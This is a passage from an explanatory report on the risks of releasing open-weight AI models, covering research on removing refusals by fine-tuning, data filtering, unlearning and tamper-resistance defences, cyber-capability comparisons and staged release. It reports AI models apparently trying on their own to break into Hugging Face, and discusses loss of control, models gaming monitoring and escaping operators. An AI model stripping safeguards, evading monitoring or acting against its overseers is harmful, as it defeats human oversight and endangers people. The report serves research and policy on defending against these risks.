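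The score is rough, because a model that can pick the right answer from four options may still give poor practical help. The study also covers only two model families, both with ordinary safeguards. Removing refusals by fine-tuning made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, which might have deterred some attackers, but editing out the refusal direction caused almost no loss of quality.

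Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on common, harmless datasets had this effect, though less strongly than training on harmful ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated such training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Harmfulness rose substantially every time, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the same data scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A company that tunes a model for customer service therefore needs to test its own version for safety, and again after each retraining.

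Developers can make such accidents less damaging. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safeguards best survived harmless training on mathematics problems when pretraining had included safety-focused data from early on. The experiment didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

An attacker can restore a model's willingness to help quickly because the knowledge is already there. Developers can try to keep it out by removing certain documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology related to biological threats, using a filter with two stages:

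1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then flagged every training document containing at least two of them. About 92% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main dataset, including a lot of harmless scientific text.

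Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology test, so the researchers adapted the questions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best defences added after the original training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes text on a dangerous subject.

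However, the 10,000-step attack is cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost $107 at Together AI's lowest rental price. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this difficulty would hold many attackers back. If it does, filtering should hinder novices most, since they are least able to judge which documents are correct.

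It is also uncertain how the result carries over to a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide some encouraging evidence from models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. But their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of training text, and they trained the two largest sizes only once.

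### What filtering can and cannot prevent

Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

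Image models have the same weakness. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a filter removed every unsafe image it detected from a model's training data, but the model still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3%. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, further training on harmless data did not increase the models' knowledge of the filtered biology.

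Filtering is hard to apply to cybersecurity because defenders need to understand attacks. A model that has never seen a software exploit may be poor at finding the flaws that exploits use. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely linked abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter well, but argues that filtering is still safer than relying on the safeguards developers now add after pretraining.

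A developer that says it filtered its data may have done much less than O'Brien and colleagues did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. Many developers don't report how much they removed, according to Casper and colleagues, so outsiders can't easily compare their methods.

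### Giving a filtered model the missing documents

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still understand text that supplied them. As with retrieval, a model can draw on any text in its prompt, even if its training data contained nothing similar.

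Adding circuit breaking to filtering closed part of this gap, because circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find a paper with a search tool, a person can too, so the model may not help much. But the person may not understand the paper, and a capable model could explain it. Casper and colleagues offer an argument for filtering. Human experts search for information in their field better than novices do, so a model ignorant of a field may also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. How well a model searches matters more now that models often work as agents, which can look things up repeatedly during a long task.

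Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss but found the filtering ineffective in worst-case tests, in which staff deliberately retrained the model for harmful tasks. They conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter, but missing information about filtering makes it hard to say which details matter.

Web access may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's testers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser for the biology tasks, so it could look up facts that the filter had removed. The filter may also have left enough related science for the model to work out some of the missing facts. Casper and colleagues list the possibility that dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data among the field's unsolved problems.

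### Unlearning

Filtering training data has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive stage of development. Unlearning instead starts with a finished model and trains it to do badly on a "forget set" of dangerous text while doing well on a "retain set" of ordinary text. One method, LLMU, increases the model's prediction errors on the forget set, while another, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of that text towards random noise.

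Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared both with their own method, TAR, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They used up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the biology versions, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Defence | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack, average |
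|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Before an attack, the unlearning methods LLMU and RMU bring the model close to guessing on dangerous biology and lower its general-knowledge score by less than two points. After the attacks, most of the dangerous knowledge is back, which suggests that unlearning had mainly hidden it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. They add that prompts can reintroduce the knowledge even when unlearning succeeds, a weakness that filtering shares.

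### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, begins with a model that has already been through unlearning. It then simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attacks work less well. Training lowers

λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has trained them for 64 steps. L_safe is low if the attacked model still fails at the dangerous subject. L_keep is low if the original model predicts ordinary text well and its internal numbers for that text stay close to what they were. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The program repeats the process 750 times.

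The choice of L_safe mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding the model for being as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text after the attack.

The table shows both TAR's advantage after an attack and the drop in general knowledge that came with it. The drop was 12.6 points in the biology version and averaged 10.6 points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% for the ordinary Llama model.

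### Why these defences looked stronger than they were

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using models and code released by the defences' developers. Like RMU, RepNoise pushes the internal numbers for harmful text towards noise, but it is meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests.

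The researchers first repeated the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The developers had reported what they saw, since their published results fell within the range of the new ones. But for each of the three attacks repeated on TAR, the most successful of the five runs brought biology accuracy above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. RepNoise also failed in some runs, as *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced it, had acknowledged in an appendix. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed on the first pass with another.

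An average over many runs is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can try several times and keep the most harmful model. If an attack works 20% of the time, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

Qi and colleagues found that small changes to ordinary training settings made the attacks more reliable. They also found that the standard test understated how much biology knowledge the first public TAR model had. The model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when the same questions were formatted as a chat. TAR's developers traced the problem to their training data and released a second version without it, but that version often gave nonsensical answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?"

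The damage went well beyond biology, as Qi and colleagues' tests of the second version show.

| Test | Original Llama 3 | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured this version's ordinary ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which a model can score fairly well without writing a coherent sentence. But the model failed 95% of school mathematics problems, so few people would choose it, and the defence had made it much less useful than the ten-point drop in its MMLU score suggests. The model also became more willing to answer harmful requests unrelated to weapons, perhaps because the new training had damaged its earlier refusal training.

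Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make limited claims about such defences, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering a model resists, and for how much training. A defence that only prevents accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would still be useful if its developer described it that way.

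Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field in 2026. Developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When outsiders test these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps, and the more durable ones tend to reduce the model's knowledge and fluency.

The 10,000-step figure for data filtering also comes from the developers of that defence, and O'Brien and Casper co-wrote both papers, so it needs outside tests too. But filtering will probably last longer than unlearning, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows. O'Brien and colleagues have also released their models, so other researchers can try to break them.

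Newer defences face the same measurement problem. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026) trained and tested one defence twice with identical settings. The defence scored 72 and then 81, while a rival scored 82. Refusal rates after an attack differed by 20 percentage points, a gap of just two answers. The paper therefore does not rank the methods. *TamperTest* partly addresses this problem by measuring safety and ordinary ability throughout an attack instead of only before and after. This can show whether a defence weakens slowly or collapses early, but it still depends on choosing strong attacks.

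*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from later learning a chosen ability, even from new data, while keeping it useful for other work. This is harder than hiding knowledge the model already has. If the method holds up in outside tests, it would address the main way to undo filtering. Tse and colleagues also see promise in mathematical guarantees about what a model can do, but nobody has demonstrated these on a model near the frontier.

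### Putting sensitive subjects in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from legitimate users too. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from an attacker. The developer could train two models, but that would be expensive. Roland and colleagues instead put each sensitive subject in a separate part of one model, so that the developer can delete that part before release.

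Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to the feed-forward block in each layer, with one module per subject. The output of the enlarged block is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the input, E₁ is the main block and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the training program reads virology text, it always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. On general text it updates the main model, and sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

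The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, even after a small fine-tuning attack, and the model did nearly as well on general text as one trained normally. An unlearning method lost most of its effect in the same attack. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while a single GRAM run produced a model whose four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations.

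GRAM also worked better than filtering when some documents were unlabelled, which matters because real filters miss things. Each model's score is the fraction of normal training needed to predict text on the removed subjects equally well, so lower is better. When half the training data had no labels, filtering scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. Once a module starts to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text as well. Part of GRAM's 0.60 is probably general language skill, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

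A developer could offer vetted customers such a model with every module switched on, and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. Someone who downloaded the published version couldn't switch the virology module back on, because its weights wouldn't be in the files. They could still try to train the model on virology or include virology papers in the prompt.

A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train a model on filtered data, teach it each sensitive subject through a LoRA adapter, and keep the adapters private. Roland and colleagues found that this worked about as well when the data was fully labelled, though performance generally fell when they switched on several adapters together. They haven't tested either method on models with more than 5 billion weights, or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Neither method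 can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

A developer can also withhold part of the model by publishing some layers and running the others on its own servers. Users then have to contact those servers for every token, which is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers if these are a small part of the model. Casper and colleagues don't count this as an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole model independently. They see it as a possible intermediate step, during which the developer can still watch for misuse and change its plans.

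## How much risk an open release adds

Because most safeguards don't survive release, a developer has to judge a model by what it could do without them. But a dangerous answer adds little risk if the person asking could have found it with a search engine or got it from an already public model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. They propose six steps for assessing it:

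1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk or get past the defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A review of seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, found that only one covered every step. The other six didn't show that open models had made the problem worse, though their findings may still be correct.

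To see how the steps work, suppose a developer plans to publish a model that is good at turning security fixes into attacks. Browser makers often publish a fix's code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw it repairs.

Suppose the threat is a criminal group with two good programmers and a rented server. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends also stating such a group's knowledge of the field, organisation, money and time, because developers often leave these assumptions vague. In this example, security fixes are public for ten days before the existing defence, an automatic update, delivers them to users. If the best open model already available needs three days to build an attack, users are exposed for seven days. If tests show that the new model needs only one day, its release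 adds two days of exposure.

The browser maker could adapt by shipping updates within four days. Exposure would then fall to three days, which is less than before the release, but the same faster updates would have cut it to one day without the release. These figures apply only if the group can lure people to a malicious website, which the model may not help with.

The result depends heavily on what the release is compared with. If a human expert needs nine days to build the attack, the new model adds eight days of exposure compared with a world without AI. If the developer would otherwise sell the model as a closed service, and the group could easily trick that service into helping, publishing the weights adds no exposure. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want assessors to examine how well a closed service's safeguards work instead of assuming they are effective.

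The method covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of, and it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and over a million dollars' worth of computing time who couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

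OpenAI trained the biology version to use a web browser and find errors that another model had inserted in laboratory protocols. It compared this version mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a form that doesn't refuse requests. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of the company's "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

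Training the model to hack on 264 security puzzles barely changed its score on harder ones. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early, which had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

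OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and went ahead. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same dangerous training. But they may have underestimated the model's absolute abilities, since their training sets were small and their tools basic. Most of the biology tests also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

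The cybersecurity result comes from a time when models were much worse at long tasks. It is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, which have improved most in the general skills that gpt-oss lacked.

### The tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test on Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's staff tested the models for knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, for general misuse, and with harmful requests in 17 languages, some of which used images or sound. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them.

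These versions gave no new help compared with existing open-weight models, and the outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Its account gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were.

The test of altered versions was also less demanding than OpenAI's. Removing refusals reveals what a model already knows, whereas OpenAI also tried to train gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks. Even the most thorough tests can show only that a system is dangerous. "They cannot show that it is safe," David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026.

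### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking skills of open and closed models on the same tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it lagged by four months. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this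 weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' list prices. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full network run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro completed fewer steps than the others. Still, an attacker with little money could afford many attempts.

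Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The score for the leading US models is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

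| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They call the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests. The simulation also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result may not carry over to a company that watches its network.

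In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate, based on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The newest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

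### Why the estimates differ

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much weaker, because closed models can improve a lot in that time. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from two months before those jumps, while the K3 evaluation compared an open model with the strongest closed models available after them.

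The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks. These are Z.AI's own figures, but the pattern is plausible because building a working attack is harder than finding a flaw. Epoch's index combines several tests into one score, so the lag it reports is an average over strengths and weaknesses. Epoch's figure also describes a different open model from AISI's July estimate, so the two figures don't show that the gap widened.

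Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out, by Raschka's measure, but seems to have been further behind in hacking. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, as a US government adviser has accused it of doing. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 little about advanced hacking. This explanation is speculative, and GLM-5.3's results suggest that open developers can train hacking skills in other ways.

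The lags don't reflect the closed models' safeguards, which may be the most important difference for marginal risk. The testers turned these safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. Criminals using the public versions have to get past them, and their accounts may be closed if the developer notices. An open model that trails by five months may therefore be the most capable hacking tool criminals can use reliably.

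### Harm that has already happened

The best-established harm is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues describe real incidents and vast numbers of such images from open image generators. These generators are a different kind of model from the chatbots and coding assistants discussed so far. Once someone with some skill has tuned a generator to depict a particular woman, anyone can use the tuned version on an ordinary laptop or phone.

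Before open image generators existed, people made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open generators made the abuse easier and let people aim it at a chosen victim. Closed image services can block such requests, so Kapoor and colleagues judge the marginal risk to be considerable. They also warn that AI-made images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

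The evidence that criminals have used altered open models for hacking is much weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Those discussions show interest but don't show that an attack succeeded. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This was a real attack, but an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that anyone altered an open one.

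*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. Lambert had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and that over a month after its release there was little public sign of damage. A few weeks after Lambert made this argument, a wave of serious software flaws appeared in late October, which people nicknamed "Black October". Lambert still largely held the same view afterward but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" understated a costly change in how companies maintain software.

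Black October doesn't settle whether open models caused more harm. Nobody has shown what share of the attacks involved an open model. Many of the flaws became public because someone disclosed them, and defenders also use AI to search for flaws.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that little misuse occurs. A company that runs a closed service can spot abuse in its records and report it, but when a criminal runs an open model on a private server, the developer has no records to examine. One altered copy can also serve many people. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no technical skill can then download.

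### Small additions that build up

Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If ten releases in a row each raised the number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous level, each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but together the ten would raise the number by 63%. Thinking Machines' case for releasing Inkling, for example, relies partly on the fact that people can already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields. Once Inkling is public, the next developer can cite it in the same way.

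The developer's reply is that the comparison is accurate, because attackers would still have had GLM-5.2 if Thinking Machines had withheld Inkling. That is a good answer for a single developer but a poor one for a government or a group of developers acting together, because they can influence the whole series of releases.

One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed reference model as well as with its latest rivals. On AISI's simulated network, the best open model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, reached 11 steps, and the best in July, K3, reached 17. A developer that kept GLM-5.2 as its reference would still count those six extra steps after other models had caught up with K3. Assessors would still have to update the comparison for changes in defences. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, and Wallace and colleagues want them to consider a model's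 total risk as well as the risk it adds.

### Whether defenders use the time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. If only closed models can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders with access to them can fix those flaws before an open model gives everyone the same ability. Anthropic did something like this when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

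But finding and repairing a flaw doesn't protect people who haven't installed the update, and publishing the repair can help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. One of the attacks could steal files from a user who merely visited a website. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

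Closed models can also do this. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and that a shortage of skilled people used to limit how many attackers could do such work. The two tests were designed differently, so they don't show which model is better. Together they suggest that software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

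Not everyone can move that fast. A hospital that needs eight months to replace an outdated system would be only partly done when an open model caught up after five. The extra time still helps, because attackers look for easy targets and every repaired system leaves them fewer. A single browser maker that ships updates sooner also protects millions of people who do nothing themselves. In biology, the preparations are different and probably slower. Tse and colleagues mention requiring DNA synthesis companies to check whether the sequences customers request are dangerous.

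### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, which fended them off partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in a US government contest for AI security tools fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. A defender who runs a model privately can also give it confidential records of an attack, and avoids the risk that a closed service will mistake the work for hacking and refuse it.

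Zhang doubts that these gains balance the risk, at least for now. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to protect against all of them. Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more, because an attacker can retry a failed attack, but a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Developers of closed models can offer their strongest models to vetted defenders without giving those models to everyone else.

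However, vetting will never reach every small company or town council that needs help. Defenders also have full access to their own systems, which attackers usually lack. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2024 that this advantage made the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. The first assumption still holds while closed models lead, but the second is less certain.

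The argument that open models also help defenders is much weaker outside computer security. A woman whose classmates make fake sexual images of her is not protected by having the same image generator. In biology, a model may help people develop vaccines, but that takes much longer than fixing software.

### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control differs from misuse in that the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see "no substantial evidence" that it belongs there. They say they will add it if evidence appears. Z.AI has an interest in the question because it publishes open models.

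A model's tendency to deceive or to resist instructions comes from its training, not from publishing its weights. Outside researchers can study an open model for such tendencies, as Apollo Research did with Inkling before release. The attempted break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, so a developer's control over the weights doesn't prevent such behaviour.

The opposing argument is that an open model is harder to contain after something goes wrong, because its developer can't shut down every copy and the people who run copies may have removed the monitoring. A system that tried to escape its operators' control also wouldn't need to steal its own weights if anyone could download them.

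Tse and colleagues accept part of this argument elsewhere in their framework. They warn that flaws in a popular open model, such as an ability to game the monitoring of a model in use, can spread to everything built on it. Because the builders don't have to install a fix, openness could plausibly make loss of control worse in this way, even if nobody has yet documented a case.

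## What developers, hosts and model hubs can control

A developer can't shut down every copy of a model it has published. But most people still download the model from a hub or use it through a host, and those companies can do some of what the developer no longer can. "Control" covers six acts: recalling a model, patching it, monitoring its use, refusing to serve someone, tracing misuse or an altered copy to its source, and holding someone responsible.

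| Act | Developer, before release | Host | Model hub | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Can withdraw the model from everyone | Can stop serving it | Can delete the page, but not existing copies | Only the owner can delete it |
| Patch | Can replace it for everyone | Can replace it for its own customers | Can offer a new version | Only the owner can install a fix |
| Monitor | Sees prompts and accounts | Sees prompts and accounts | Sees downloads, but not use | No outsider sees anything |
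| Refuse service | Can close an account | Can close an account | Can require approval for downloads | Nobody can |
| Trace | Knows the account and the version | Knows the account and the version | Knows who uploaded a model and which parent they declared | Outsiders have only clues in the output or weights |
| Hold responsible | Has a contract with each user | Has a contract with each customer | Has terms for uploaders and downloaders | Someone must first identify the owner |

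A closed developer can usually do all six. *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, points out that open weights can divide the work among a developer, a hub, a team that fine-tunes the model and a company that builds a product on it. This makes it harder to decide who is at fault when something goes wrong. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

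### Widening access in stages

The developer has most control before release. Under a staged release, it gives up that control gradually and can stop if it discovers a problem. Thinking Machines proposes four main stages:

1. **Limited access.** Selected defenders use the model through the developer's service, so they can find and repair flaws before others exploit them.
2. **Monitored access.** The public can use the service, while the developer watches for misuse.
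3. **Hosted fine-tuning.** Customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the developer's machines.
4. **Open weights.** Anyone can download the model.

At each point, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company doesn't treat these options as a fixed sequence that must end in publication.

Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than selling access to a model's answers, because a customer may train away the model's refusals. But the developer can still see what customers do and cut off their access. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this approach. Casper and colleagues note that a developer that wants to learn how people would misuse the open model has to leave customers' training data largely unrestricted.

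The monitored stages may also miss people who plan to misuse a model, because anyone who knows the weights will be public in two weeks can wait. Little sign of misuse during these stages is therefore weak evidence that release is safe. When Thinking Machines made the proposal in July 2026, it had not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage.

Staged release used to be rare, or at least rarely documented. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5.

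### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, this ability "developed faster than we expected". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks on Chrome, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

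Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. According to Axios, the company also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the release date as 25 August, while Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August.

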